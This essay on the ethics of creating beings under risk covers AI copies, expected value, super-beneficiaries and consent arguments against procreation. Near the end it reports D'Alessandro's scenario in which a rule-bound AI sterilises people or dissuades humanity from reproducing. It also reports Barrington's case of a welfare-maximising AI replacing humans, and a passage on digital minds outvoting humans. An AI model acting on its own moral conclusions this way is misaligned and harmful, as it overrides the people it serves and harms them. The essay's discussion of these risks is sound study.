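Ex post theories differ on which case is worse. A developer who aims to have no victims should prefer a shared fate, which gives her a 99% chance of success. So should an egalitarian, because copies with a shared fate all fare the same. (Thomas sets egalitarian reasons aside and accepts that they may conflict with Personwise Supervenience.) A developer who is cautious about the total should prefer independent fates, because they make a million miserable lives practically impossible.

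Caution about the total number of miserable lives is easier to defend than caution only about having any victim at all. Someone who cared only about the chance of having a victim would take a 1% risk of a million miserable lives over the certainty of one. But suppose a critic condemns the developer because the copies' fates are independent and she therefore knows that thousands will suffer. If a million couples each had a child at the same odds, about 10,000 of the children would also be miserable, though each couple would have taken only a 1% risk. If every couple acted permissibly, the critic has to explain why one person who makes the million decisions at once does not. Part of the explanation might be that she controls the whole group and could make fewer copies.

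Copies of an AI system are probably more likely than human children to fare well or badly together. They have the same design and training, so a flaw that made one suffer could well affect the others, though their welfare may vary more if they do different work under different conditions. A developer who is risk-averse about total welfare therefore has a reason to use several unrelated designs, even if this has some drawbacks. A developer who considers only expected total welfare or each copy's prospects has no such reason, provided every design has the same odds of producing good and bad lives.

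Exact copies also raise the question of whether each one counts separately. *Replication Ethics* (2017) discusses how to value sets of very similar lives, including views on which repeating a life adds less value or none. If repetition added nothing, a million copies living the same life would count as one. The shared gamble would then be worth +9.8 instead of +9.8 million. A million identical miserable lives would also be no worse than one, which is very hard to believe because every copy would feel its own pain. The paper claims no fully satisfactory answer and strongly urges caution.

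A shared fate has a large advantage if the developer can proceed in stages. She could make one copy, see how it fares, and make the rest only if its life is good. This would roughly double the expected total, to about 19.8 million, and at most one copy would be miserable. With independent fates, she would learn nothing about the others from the first copy. So even a theory that treats the two cases alike when she must make all the copies or none would distinguish them if she could test one first.

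Testing works only if she can tell whether the first copy is miserable and is willing to stop if it is. In a podcast interview recorded in December 2025 and published by Qureshi and Wiblin, the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen told Qureshi there is a real possibility that large numbers of AI systems with morally significant mental states will exist before there is any superintelligent system to help people reason about them. He also compared the treatment of AI systems with factory farming, which became much harder to give up once people depended on cheap meat.

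## How strong is the case for creating beings whenever expected value is positive?

On Thomas's offsetting view, the prospect of a good life can excuse the risk of a bad one but never makes creation a duty. Defenders of expected value think a good life makes the world better, so the chance of one is a reason to create the being. They weigh that reason against the risk of misery according to the probability of each.

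### What refusing every gamble would cost

Suppose a developer could create a billion beings, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a life at −1,000 welfare and otherwise a life at +20. About 1,000 of them would be miserable, with a total welfare of −1 million, and the rest would have a total of almost +20 billion. Under maximin, the developer should create nobody. A defender of expected value would consider that an enormous loss, because it gives up about 20,000 units of welfare for every unit of misery it prevents.

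This argument assumes that probabilities matter, which the examples of driving and flying make hard to deny. It also assumes that good lives have value even if nobody would have missed them had they never existed. The examples don't support this second assumption, because they involve people who already exist.

### How added lives count

The +9.8 in the original example is only the being's own expected welfare. To decide whether to create the being, a chooser also needs a theory of how an extra life changes the value of the outcome, and the expected value formula doesn't include one.

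The total view adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, so a new life counts for its welfare level. A critical-level view first deducts a fixed amount from the welfare of each new life (15 in the table below). An existing-people view counts only the welfare of those who already exist or will exist whatever the chooser does.

| View | A life at +20 adds | A life at −1,000 adds | Expected value of creating |
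|---|---|---|---|
| Total | +20 | −1,000 | +9.8 |
| Critical level of 15 | +5 | −1,015 | −5.2 |
| Existing people only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Existing people, plus any miserable new lives | 0 | −1,000 | −10 |

Under the critical-level view, creation is unacceptable because subtracting 15 from the expected value of 9.8 gives a negative result. Creation would be acceptable if the risk of misery were below about 0.49%.

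The existing-people view gives 0 at any level of risk. Even a being certain to live at −1,000 would count for nothing, so the view would permit creating it for somebody's amusement. Counting the miserable lives but not the happy ones avoids this, but it leads to the same ban that Vetter reached. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that the strict view also gives us no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. They expect most people to reject it because of this, though a milder view that gives existing people some extra weight may have wider appeal.

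Someone unsure whether to accept the total view or the critical-level view could weight the value each assigns to creation by her confidence in that view. Creation would then have positive expected value unless she were more than about 65% confident in the critical-level view. This assumes that a unit of value means the same thing on both views, which is far from obvious.

### The repugnant conclusion

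The best-known objection to the total view is what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. The total view implies that, however good the lives in a population are, some much larger population of lives barely worth living would be better. For example, ten billion lives at +100 have a total welfare of 1 trillion, but two trillion lives at +1 have a total of 2 trillion.

Unlike a couple deciding whether to have a child, an AI developer might have to choose between running a few flourishing systems and running a great many barely content ones on the same computing power. Shulman and Bostrom note that if welfare grows more slowly than resource use as minds get larger, vast numbers of tiny minds would produce the greatest total welfare. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2026) discusses a version with insects, which the philosopher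 Jeff Sebo calls the "rebugnant conclusion": if ants would experience more pleasure in total than humans, then, other things equal, we should bring about the ants. Sebo accepts this in principle, but adds that in practice it may be hard to ensure that insects have good lives on balance, since so many die young.

The best reply to the objection is an argument that the conclusion follows from steps most people accept. Take three populations:

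| Population | Ten people | Another thousand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 each | – | 1,000 |
| B | 101 each | 1 each | 2,010 |
| C | 2 each | 2 each | 2,020 |

B seems better than A, because the original ten gain and the newcomers all have lives worth living. C seems better than B, because it has more total welfare and shares it equally. If both judgments are right, C is better than A, although nobody in C has welfare above 2. With larger numbers, the same steps lead from any excellent population to an enormous one with lives barely above zero.

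A defender of the critical-level view rejects the first step. Each newcomer at 1 counts as −14, so B is much worse than A even though nobody in B has a bad life and the original ten are better off. But the view also implies that creating one miserable being is better than creating six happy ones, because one new life at −10 counts as −25 and six new lives at +10 count as −30. I find it hard to see this as an improvement on the repugnant conclusion.

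The reply covers only part of the problem. The total view also implies that a population with many miserable lives can be better than one in which everyone flourishes, as long as it also contains enough lives at +1. The argument from A to C doesn't support this, because it never adds a life below zero. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* objects that a book by the philosopher William MacAskill never addresses whether happy lives can outweigh miserable ones. Anyone who wants to use expected value for risky creation has to answer that question.

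### Giving suffering more weight

One answer is that they can, but at a discount like the one McMahan suggested. Suppose a chooser multiplies the value of every life with negative value by a weight w. The expected value of creating the being is then 19.8 − 10w, which is positive only if w is below 1.98. A weight of 1.5 lowers the highest acceptable risk from 1.96% to about 1.3%, and a weight of 10 lowers it to about 0.2%.

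A suffering weight applies even when the chooser knows exactly how every life will go, whereas the risk-weighted rule borrowed from Buchak gives extra weight to bad outcomes only when there is some uncertainty.

Woodard, in *The Value and Significance of Ill-Being*, quotes an example from the philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld that seems to support giving suffering more weight than joy. Mayerfeld imagines a drug that gives people a joy as intense as the pain that anaesthesia prevents, and he thinks providing it would matter less than providing anaesthesia. Most people would surely agree, but they may be responding to a stronger duty to relieve suffering rather than to any difference in value. Woodard therefore suggests setting actions aside and asks whether moving from −10 to −1 makes as much difference to a person's life as moving from 1 to 10, where the numbers measure amounts of pain and pleasure.

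To answer this, we would need to tell when a pain and a pleasure are equal in amount without first deciding how much each one matters. Woodard tries to compare half an hour in a warm bath with half an hour of being cold, but can't do so confidently. He suspects that his sense of how intense the feelings are already reflects how good or bad he thinks they are.

The −1,000 in the example is a welfare level, so it already includes how much the pain matters to the one who suffers it. Doubling it because pain harms people more than an equal pleasure benefits them would count that difference twice. Someone making the choice can still double it if she thinks misery matters more morally than its harm to the sufferer alone would imply, but she needs a separate reason for thinking so.

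One argument against giving suffering extra weight appeals to evolution. Shulman and Bostrom observe that a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal or mating improves them nearly as much. Evolution may therefore have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures. Perhaps we weight suffering heavily only because we have never felt equally intense pleasures, and digital minds could be built to feel them. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the "evolutionary asymmetry objection"* questions whether the reproductive gains and losses were so unequal.

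Even if they were, the evolutionary argument would mostly affect the numbers in the table. A digital mind with more intense pleasures might have a good life worth +200 instead of +20, which would make creation much more attractive at any of the weights above, but the argument wouldn't show that a chooser should use a weight of 1.

### When no pleasure is enough

As long as the weight on misery is finite, a large enough good can still make up for it. At a weight of 10, the good life would have to be worth about 101 instead of 20 for creating the being to break even. The philosopher Thomas Hurka describes a limiting case in which some pain is so bad that it outweighs any pleasure.

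*Pessimism about the Future* argues that it is as reasonable to believe as to deny that no amount of pleasure could make up for an hour of severe torture by electric shock. The usual objection is that we could line up a series of painful hours, from a sore hangnail to torture, each only slightly worse than the one before. Somewhere in the series, a tiny increase in voltage would have to turn a pain that pleasure can outweigh into one that it can't. The paper replies that we can know torture is agony and hangnail pain isn't without knowing exactly where agony begins, just as we can know a smooth-headed man is bald without knowing how many hairs make the difference.

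Another objection is that if the hour of torture were split into 3,600 separate seconds scattered across an extremely long and happy life, choosing death to avoid them would seem a mistake. But torture also involves dread and humiliation that build up over time, so the scattered seconds may leave out much of what makes the hour so bad.

The paper's best point is that hardly any of the people who weigh torture against pleasure have been tortured, and those who have may not be able to recall what it was like. The writer Harriet Martineau, who had a uterine tumour, found that once her pains had passed she could remember only that they had occurred. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who is sure that happiness can outweigh such suffering, but a weaker reason to believe that it can't.

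How Hurka's limiting case affects creation depends on why the pain outweighs every pleasure. If the pain is infinitely bad, any chance of it makes the expected value of creation infinitely negative, and the verdict is the same as under maximin. But the pain may instead outweigh every pleasure because there is a limit to how good a life can be. If no life could be worth more than +500, a life at −1,000 would outweigh any good life, but a 1% risk of it would lower the expected value of creation by only 10. With a 99% chance of a life at +20, the expected value would still be +9.8.

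The ceiling fits ordinary behaviour better than the view that torture is infinitely bad. Someone might refuse an hour of torture whatever pleasures were offered in return, and still holiday in a country where tourists are very occasionally kidnapped and tortured. If she thought torture infinitely bad, no holiday could be worth that risk.

### Minds that benefit more than we do

Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could exceed any limits on human happiness. They call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, and list nine ways digital minds might become super-beneficiaries. Some are fairly mundane, such as lower living costs and quick copying. A digital mind might also think thousands of times faster than a human, fitting thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. More speculatively, it might feel kinds of bliss that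 no human brain can produce. If well-being means getting what one wants, its designers could give it desires that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a desire that there be at least fourteen stars.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that the paper conflates one mind that benefits more than any human with many minds that benefit more than humans only when added together. The total view doesn't distinguish these cases, but other views do. Suppose a single mind has a thousand times the capacity for happiness and misery of the being in the example, so that its welfare would be either +20,000 or −1,000,000. Its expected welfare is +9,800, and the critical-level view deducts 15 for each being created, which leaves +9,785. A thousand ordinary beings at the original odds have the same total expected welfare, but the deduction applies to each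 of them, so the value of creating them is −5,200.

A suffering weight does not weaken in this way. If a mind's capacity for misery grows as fast as its capacity for happiness, creation is still favourable only if the weight is below 1.98, and a mistake would be a thousand times worse.

On the total view, it would be immensely good to fill the future with super-beneficiaries, and Shulman and Bostrom say that on many views of this kind, failing to do so would be an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that humans have a reason not to create beings with such strong claims, because once they existed, we might have to hand over our resources to them. The existing-people view supports his argument if the people who would lose out are alive now, but less clearly if they belong to a later generation, because the choice to create digital minds would also affect which people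 are born.

If super-beneficiaries already exist, that view no longer protects us, because they are existing beings too. Simple utilitarianism would have us transfer everything to them and let humanity die out once we were no longer useful. Other moral theories don't go that far, but Shulman and Bostrom show that even ordinary principles could harm us. If digital minds had an equal right to a basic income and could copy themselves quickly, an equal payment would soon fall below what a human needs to live. Majority rule would also let them change the tax and property laws.

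Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise that gives 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. On the total view, this is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. It could also be very good for humans, since 0.01% of the resources of a world a million times richer than ours is a hundred times what we have now. The bargain would be hard to keep when one side vastly outnumbers the other. They suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold it, though they think designing beings to consent raises an ethical question.

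In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) proposes a safeguard against AI systems that might carry out the replacement themselves. He imagines that the resources needed to make a hundred humans happy could instead make a million super-beneficiaries ten times happier. An AI system trained to maximise well-being might rate the swap as a great improvement. Barrington would train the system never to perform certain acts, whatever good they might do. He prefers this to teaching it that humans are worth more, because a capable system could discover that this is false or draw strange conclusions from it. His approach blocks killing humans, but it leaves open whether we ought to create super-beneficiaries with resources that no human needs.

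### Minds that may feel nothing

The super-beneficiaries discussed so far are assumed to be conscious. Under expected value, doubt about whether a being is sentient reduces its weight, but large enough numbers can cancel the reduction. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, reviewing books by Sebo, Jonathan Birch and Webb Keane, give the example of insects, of which there are about 10 million trillion. If there is a 10% chance that insects are sentient, and each would have a millionth of a human's sentience, then together they count for as much as a trillion humans, more than a hundred times the number alive.

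The same calculation applies to AI systems that don't exist yet. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong ask whether Sebo's principles would support a planet covered in server farms, with a 1% chance of hosting a hundred trillion blissful AI minds and a modest human population to maintain them. On expected value, those servers count as a trillion happy minds. If they needed all the space and energy that people now use, expected value could favour letting about eight billion people die to make room, despite a 99% chance that nobody on the resulting planet would feel anything.

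Appealing to caution doesn't clearly protect people. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that a precautionary rule has to specify which mistake to avoid. We will give the servers more than their 1% if we most want to avoid mistreating a being that can feel, but less if we most want to avoid sacrificing humans for nothing.

Sebo replies that we may give some priority to ourselves and to those we have relationships with, partly because we have to look after ourselves to help anyone else. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find this too convenient, since his reasons are mostly practical and could stop applying. They are equally suspicious of the claim that humans are just above the threshold for the highest possible moral status. They agree that certain principles would require us to give up our priority, but one of them is tempted to accept that result, while the other is more inclined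 to reject or qualify the principles.

The second response seems better, at least for beings who don't exist yet. The eight billion people would lose their lives, but the AI minds would lose nothing by never being built. An expected-value chooser can respect this difference by giving existing people extra weight or by ruling out certain ways of harming them. She can still hold that creating a good new life is worthwhile when nobody has to die for it.

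### Tiny probabilities of huge value

Sebo extends this reasoning in what he calls "Pascal's bugging". Microbes are very unlikely to be sentient, but there are so many of them that their expected welfare might outweigh ours. He suggests we should still keep humanity going, partly because our descendants might settle the galaxy and create many more microbes.

A remote possibility can decide the original example just as easily. If we add a one-in-a-billion chance that the being lives at +1 trillion, the expected value of creation rises by 1,000. Creation would then be favourable even with a 99% chance of a life at −1,000, since the expected value would be about +10. Expected value therefore shares the fault found earlier in maximin, because it lets a one-in-a-billion column decide everything whenever the stakes in that column are large enough.

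A possible life at −1 trillion would cancel out one at +1 trillion only if the two were equally probable. *Pessimism about the Future* treats unimaginable goods and bads as cancelling out. But if the terrible life were more probable by just one in a hundred billion, a difference too small for anyone to estimate, the being's expected value would fall by 10, from +9.8 to −0.2.

Another reply is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Barrington objects that this makes a tiny risk of killing one person no worse than the same risk of killing a billion. For breaches of duty, he prefers to round an act's expected seriousness to zero when it is very small, rather than its probability. A one-in-a-billion risk of killing one person then rounds to zero, but the same risk of killing a billion people amounts to one expected death and may still count. This makes sense for duties, but it would bring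 back the original problem if applied to welfare, because a one-in-a-billion chance of +1 trillion has an expected value of 1,000, which would not round to zero.

The best reply is probably to limit how good or bad any outcome can be. If no life could count for more than 10,000 in either direction, a one-in-a-billion chance could change the expected value by no more than 0.00001, and ordinary risks would again decide the choice. This limit has almost no drawbacks for a couple considering one child. A developer would need to limit the total as well, because a one-in-a-billion chance of creating a trillion happy beings at +20 still has an expected value of 20,000. But if total value has a limit, extra lives, whether happy or miserable, must eventually count for less and less as the population grows.

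## May a serious risk be imposed on a being that cannot consent?

Maximin and expected value are both ways to judge creation by its possible outcomes. Another approach is to consider whether the person deciding could justify the risk to the being who bears it. For adults, consent often provides that justification. A mountaineer accepts the chance of a crippling fall, so nobody else has to justify it to her. A being who doesn't exist yet can't consent, so its creator needs some other justification.

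### Rescues and gifts

In an example from Magnusson, surgeons may operate on an unconscious patient with a serious head injury, even though the operation could paralyse her, because she needs it to survive. They may not perform risky surgery on her to improve her mind or her looks. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin explained this difference in a 1999 article by distinguishing benefits that prevent a greater harm from "pure benefits", which are good to have but don't protect anyone from harm. She holds that we may seriously harm people without their consent to spare them something worse, but not to give them a pure benefit.

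*The Hypothetical Consent Objection to Anti-Natalism* (Singh, 2018) retells Seana Shiffrin's main example. A rich man wants to share his wealth with people on a nearby island, though they don't need money. His only way to deliver it is to drop cubes of gold from his plane, and he takes care not to hit anyone. Most of the islanders are surprised and happy, but one cube breaks a man's arm. The injured man may be better off overall, yet he seems to have a complaint. A drowning man has no such complaint against a rescuer who breaks his arm while pulling him from the water.

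Shiffrin thinks creating a child resembles dropping the gold. Nobody needs rescuing from non-existence, so even a very good life is a pure benefit, and it comes with pain, loss and death. The comparison has the same weakness as Häyry's sealed box. We may sympathize with the islander largely because he lost a sound arm, and being created involves no such loss.

Singh allows pure benefits to justify trivial harms. For example, a tour leader on a train might wake sleeping passengers with a mild electric shock through their seats so that they can see a magnificent sunset. That seems excusable, but it wouldn't be if the shock might scar them. Singh thinks every human life contains too much serious harm to qualify for this exception.

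A small chance of serious harm is a different matter. Vance, in *A Risk-Based Argument for Anti-Natalism*, quotes the philosopher David DeGrazia's observation that parents let their children join the Scouts, play team sports and ride in cars, often without doing anything wrong. A day at the beach is a pure benefit, and the drive there could kill the child. Unless these parents act wrongly, a pure benefit can justify a serious risk if the risk is small enough. Shiffrin's distinction therefore can't condemn creation on grounds of risk until someone says how large the risk is. (It may still count against the burdens that every life is certain to include.)

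Shiffrin thinks it is wrong to have children without a commitment to share or relieve the burdens they will face, but she doesn't conclude that having children is always wrong. Singh doubts that such a commitment helps, because compensating someone afterwards doesn't make the original harm permissible. This is a fair objection to paying damages, but a commitment made beforehand can also improve the child's prospects. Parents who are ready to care for a sick child make some of the worst outcomes less bad, though they can't do much about misery that no care would relieve.

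### Would the being have agreed?

Surgeons can say that an unconscious patient would have agreed to the operation, and parents might say the same about their child. The essay *Against Anti-natalism* compares parents to paramedics who stitch up an unconscious stranger. It distinguishes violating someone's consent from reasonably presuming it, and describes relying on the person's later thanks as a gamble that is often worth taking. But the paramedics are preventing a death, so Shiffrin can approve of them too. For pure benefits, which don't prevent or relieve harm, she thinks we should presume that the person would refuse.

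Singh considers two ways to judge what someone would agree to. The first is to consult the person's own aims and attitudes, but a child who doesn't exist has none. Parents can guess what their child will want from their own genes and circumstances, though siblings often want very different things. The second is to ask what any reasonable person would want, which is how people defend compulsory schooling and taxes on cigarettes. Singh replies that these policies prevent harm, since a lack of education can ruin a life and smoking causes disease.

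This reply makes Shiffrin's distinction seem less clear. Schooling prevents harm if we treat an educated life as the normal standard, and gives a pure benefit if we don't. Parents can't appeal to this uncertainty, however, because a child who is never conceived doesn't fall below any standard.

Vance, following Shiffrin, says it is easiest to presume consent when the harm prevents a greater one, is minor, is temporary or reversible, and fits the person's attitude to risk. Having a child meets none of these conditions. The last condition may be less of an obstacle than he suggests, because Buchak's cautious default could stand in for an unknown attitude to risk. Presumed consent would then permit creating the being in the running example if the risk is below roughly 0.8% and forbid it if the risk is higher. Someone who agrees with Shiffrin about pure benefits won't accept this approach, but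 it avoids assuming that every child would consent.

A related reply is that most people are glad to be alive. Vance quotes Rivka Weinberg, who defends having children under some conditions in *The Risk of a Lifetime* (2016), as saying that "most informed, competent agents seem to regard life as a reasonable risk". This is evidence about the odds, but it comes from people who already know roughly how their own lives have gone, and it leaves out infants who lived briefly in pain. In the running example, 99 beings in a hundred might be grateful, but their gratitude would not justify the risk to the one who is miserable.

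Vance also borrows an argument from Elizabeth Harman. A woman who becomes pregnant through rape may love the child and be glad, overall, that events led to its birth. Her gladness isn't consent to the rape, and her attacker still wronged her. The case shows that later endorsement isn't enough to make an act permissible, but not that endorsement is irrelevant when nobody refused the act.

Pruss (2026), in *Antinatalism and proxy consent*, suggests that parents can consent for the child. Doctors normally turn to parents when a young patient can't decide, so it seems reasonable to accept the parents' decision here as well. But we expect a proxy to act for the patient's sake, and would-be parents often want the child very badly for themselves. Even the parents of an existing child can't authorise just any danger, so parents who may decide for a child still need a good reason for their decision.

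### Before there is anyone to refuse

A more radical reply is that consent doesn't apply, because nobody exists who could refuse. Shiffrin answers with the example of a bomb hidden in a kindergarten with a timer set for seven years. The children it will kill haven't been born when someone plants it, but planting it still leads to a violation of their rights.

The bomb example shows that an act can wrong people who don't yet exist, but not that creating someone wrongs them. The children would have gone on living if nobody had planted the bomb, whereas a child whose parents waited for consent would never have lived. *Against Anti-natalism* adds that a right should benefit its holder in expectation, and a right not to be created usually wouldn't. This reply depends on the being's prospects, so it has the same limits as the ex ante defence.

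As Singh reports, Weinberg argues that children have no right to be asked, so their parents may act paternalistically on their behalf. Singh replies that serious harm needs a justification whether or not the person harmed has a right to consent. That seems correct, since a surgeon needs a reason to operate on a newborn even though the newborn can't consent. But the impossibility of consent doesn't prove that creation is wrong. It means that consent can't justify creating a child, though the child's likely good life still might.

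Magnusson (2026) has become more sympathetic to the consent argument than most of its critics are. In *On the Consent-Based Argument for Anti-Natalism*, he considers replies based on paternalism, hypothetical consent and compensation, among others. He finds them less persuasive than they first appear and concludes that the argument is still a serious challenge to having children.

### Magnusson's principles

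In his earlier paper, Magnusson looks for a principle about risk that would condemn having children without assuming that most lives are bad. He starts from Benatar's comparison of procreation with Russian roulette, in which the parents aim the gun at their child. The comparison suggests that nobody may impose a *highly probable* risk of catastrophic harm on others without their consent. Magnusson finds this principle plausible, apart from cases such as emergency surgery. But a revolver with one loaded chamber fires one time in six, which is not highly probable, and he thinks most children face a far smaller risk of a life that isn't worthwhile.

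Benatar answers that catastrophe is more common than we admit, and cites estimates that up to half of men and a third of women will develop cancer. Magnusson doubts that cancer usually makes a life not worthwhile. He imagines a drug that would very probably cure a patient but erase all memory of his family and friends. Many people would think taking it a mistake. The example is weaker evidence than Magnusson supposes, since a patient who refuses the drug might think that losing everyone he loves is even worse than the cancer. Still, many people with cancer have worthwhile lives, and the principle applies only to children at unusually high risk.

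Dropping the condition about probability gives the sweeping ban that Magnusson rejected in Häyry's case. He finds more promise in the principle that nobody may impose *any* risk of catastrophic harm on another person without consent unless this is necessary to advance that person's essential interests. Essential interests are those a person must satisfy to have a minimally decent life, such as staying alive, being free of extreme pain and having enough to live on. An act is necessary if the person would certainly be worse off in these respects without it. Emergency surgery passes this test, but creating a child never does, because an uncreated child has no interests to advance.

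This principle appeals to antinatalists because it lets them admit that the odds of catastrophe are low. Magnusson imagines a button that, when pressed, has a one-in-ten-billion chance of giving an unsuspecting victim a major electric shock. If there is no good reason to press it, even that tiny chance counts strongly against doing so. But people who have children usually have reasons, including the good life they expect the child to have. The example shows that imposing a risk needs some justification, but the principle is much stronger because it requires that justification to come from the victim's essential interests alone.

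Magnusson himself raises two objections. First, the essential needs of parents or others could perhaps justify having a child. Similarly, if a grenade lands in your house during a war, you may arguably throw it back into the street to protect your family, although this endangers strangers. Second, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler conjectures that much of what we value in life depends on other people living on after us. If he is right, that might justify at least enough births to keep humanity going.

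His other objection concerns Aurora, a musically gifted girl whose parents put her through rigorous training for most of her childhood. She becomes a happy and successful pianist, but the training might have left her isolated and miserable, and she could have had a decent life without it. If her parents acted permissibly, a large benefit that isn't essential can sometimes justify a serious risk. Magnusson admits that the example is controversial. He concludes only that his third principle could support antinatalism, and leaves antinatalists to explain why the likelihood of a good life isn't enough to justify the risk.

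The drive taken purely for pleasure is a harder case for the principle than Aurora. The pedestrian's essential interests don't depend on the drive, so the principle forbids it, however careful the driver. An antinatalist could reply that the pedestrian benefits from living under rules that let everyone drive for pleasure. But she could do without that benefit. If it can justify a small risk of killing her, the antinatalist has to explain why a whole good life can't justify a small risk of misery.

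### Lives worth living but not worth starting

Vance's argument applies even when there is no risk that the new life will be bad overall. He takes from Benatar a distinction between lives worth living and lives worth starting. A woman with disabling chronic pain may have a life that is good overall, but Vance thinks her parents may still have been wrong to create her if they knew such pain was likely.

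Suppose a child has a 75% chance of a life at +20 and a 25% chance of suffering a severe harm that lowers it to +5 (the welfare levels are invented). Expected value favours creating the child because the average outcome is +16.25, and maximin does too because the worst outcome is +5. Vance would still object that the parents are imposing too high a risk of severe harm on someone who hasn't agreed to it.

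He supports this with a story about Barry, who lives in a world where everybody dies at 40. Barry discovers an engineered virus that would extend lives by 80 years on average. It would also leave a quarter of people with something horrific, such as a debilitating disease or a disposition to commit murder. The virus is deteriorating, which leaves him no time to ask anyone, so he releases it. Vance expects many readers to condemn Barry even if most of his victims gain overall.

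Vance notes that Barry's victims already exist. He thinks this makes parents look worse, because Barry at least saves people from an early death. But it makes Barry look worse in another way, because someone who falls ill from the virus at 30 suffers a comparative harm, unlike a child with an unavoidable illness.

The figure of 25% is meant to match the risk that real parents impose. Vance estimates these chances for a child born in the United States:

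| Harm | Child suffers it | Child inflicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical violence against a partner | 29% (severe) | 14% |
| Rape | 12% | 3% |
| Disabling chronic pain | 8.5% | – |
| Child abuse | 6.75% (severe) | 3% |
| Suicide | 1.6% | – |
| A seriously debilitating disease, such as multiple sclerosis | 1.5% | – |
| Murder | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Death before the age of five | 0.65% | – |

The figures add up to 81.2%, but some people appear in several rows, so Vance conservatively estimates that "at least 25%" will suffer something truly horrific. Harms inflicted by the child make up 20.5 points of the total, and those harms can't support a claim about what the child will suffer. Vance also had no data on how many people abuse partners or children, so he assumed half as many abusers as victims.

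Even so, the first row alone is 29%, so the 25% figure follows if every case in that row counts as horrific. But the survey category behind it is broad, ranging from a blow with a fist to choking and deliberate burning. Without that row, the harms suffered would affect 12% of children if they overlapped completely and 31.7% if they never overlapped. These numbers are still alarming, but they are national averages, and the odds for a particular couple's child can be much lower or higher. They therefore don't establish Vance's claim that every act of procreation carries a risk of at least 25%.

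Vance argues that a risk can count against having a child even if everyone runs it. Some might compare such a risk to the child's lack of wings, which is no objection to having the child. Vance replies that lacking wings doesn't hurt, while chronic pain would be bad even if everybody had it. His reply is convincing about pain, but it doesn't establish how much pain, or what chance of it, makes a life not worth starting.

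To support this, he relies partly on the example of a couple who use IVF and select embryos that will be born without legs. Most people would disapprove, but the couple could have chosen other embryos, and their choice would look very different if this were the only child they could have. Vance's argument that parents are complicit in their children's crimes has a similar weakness. He imagines a woman who picks the two embryos that an AI system predicts will become a rapist and a murderer, and discards the rest.

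Vance argues that readers who remain unsure should still refrain from an act if it isn't clearly permissible but refraining clearly is. For example, a worker who thinks there is a 25% chance that a child has climbed into an old car shouldn't crush it. But the worker loses almost nothing by checking the car first, while people who never have children may give up something central to their lives. If we applied the principle to every moral doubt, it would work like maximin for moral opinions, because we would always follow the strictest plausible view.

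Vance does not want human extinction, and he thinks having children could become permissible if society reduced the risks enough. He accepts that people may impose a negligible risk of severe harm to secure significant benefits, as sober drivers do. His disagreement with most parents is therefore largely about how much risk is too much. He names no limit, so it is unclear whether a 1% chance of extreme misery would exceed it.

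### An AI system that followed the rules strictly

D'Alessandro, in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, asks what a powerful AI system might do if its makers gave it principles of this kind. Suppose it believed that harmful acts are wrong unless their benefits are dramatically greater than their harms. If the pleasures of a typical life don't exceed its pains by that much, the system would conclude that having children is wrong, even if most lives are good. A rule against seriously harming people without their consent supports the same conclusion. Depending on how it ranked its duties, the system might try to talk humanity out of reproducing, or sterilise people so that they couldn't use it to create many more beings. D'Alessandro, who isn't recommending antinatalism, suspects that most people whose principles led there would start to doubt the principles, and he warns that an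 AI system might not. He also considers a milder rule under which harms count only twice as much as benefits, but creating the being in the running example would narrowly fail even this test, with 19.8 expected units of benefit against 10 of harm.

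## Does the case against creating sentient AI also condemn having children?

Many people think it would be wrong to build an AI system that might suffer terribly, but see nothing wrong with having a child who might. Yet both choices create a being that can't consent and that would have lost nothing by never existing. Anyone who opposes only the AI system therefore has to point to some difference between the two cases. They might argue that AI suffering could be far worse, that humanity could avoid it entirely, or that nobody knows how likely it is.

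### Beckers's argument for a ban

Beckers, in *AAAI*, argues that people should support a ban on conscious AI if they believe that a future AI could be far more intelligent than any human and that it could suffer. He considers both beliefs controversial.

If an AI can have superhuman intelligence, Beckers sees no reason why it could not also suffer far more than any human can. He calls this "supersuffering". Suffering also adds up across individuals more readily than intelligence does. Two identical agents may be no cleverer than one, but torturing both is clearly worse than torturing one.

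Some of his scenarios involve cruelty. In one, visitors to an attraction pay to electrocute a conscious hologram of an executed murderer, and each goes home with a keychain in which another copy endlessly relives the execution. Laws might forbid that, but they wouldn't prevent accidents. If an AI felt empathy by reproducing whatever suffering it observed, it might experience all recorded human suffering a million times in a second. A software fault could also make billions of systems suffer before anyone noticed.

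Beckers considers three possible reasons for building conscious AI anyway. One is that everything people do carries some risk of extreme suffering. Even a cure for cancer might lead to a deadly virus or save the life of a future dictator. He replies that extreme AI suffering is "certainly avoidable" because it will never happen if nobody tries to build a conscious AI, whereas no acceptable policy can guarantee that humans will never suffer extremely.

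Another objection to the case against creating sentient AI is that the AI might feel extreme pleasure instead of extreme suffering. Beckers replies that people deserve more blame for causing suffering than praise for causing an equal amount of pleasure, and that this gap widens as the amounts increase. For example, it would be wrong to press a button that was equally likely to break a stranger's leg or heal someone's broken leg.

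The last reason is that AI would benefit humanity. Beckers answers that AI might also devastate humanity, and that people may be able to flourish without it. Beckers also argues that an AI's suffering counts as much as a human's, so supersuffering would far outweigh any human gain. The point about flourishing without AI is weak, because a benefit can be worth having even if people could do without it. The argument therefore depends mainly on how bad the suffering might be.

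### Maximin or expected blame?

Beckers never estimates the probability of supersuffering. He holds that its mere possibility takes precedence over the expected benefits to humanity, and that people could drop the ban if they found a method certain to avoid supersuffering. A follower of maximin would set much the same condition. But when he discusses pleasure, he compares the "expected blameworthiness" of continuing AI research with that of stopping it, which requires probabilities.

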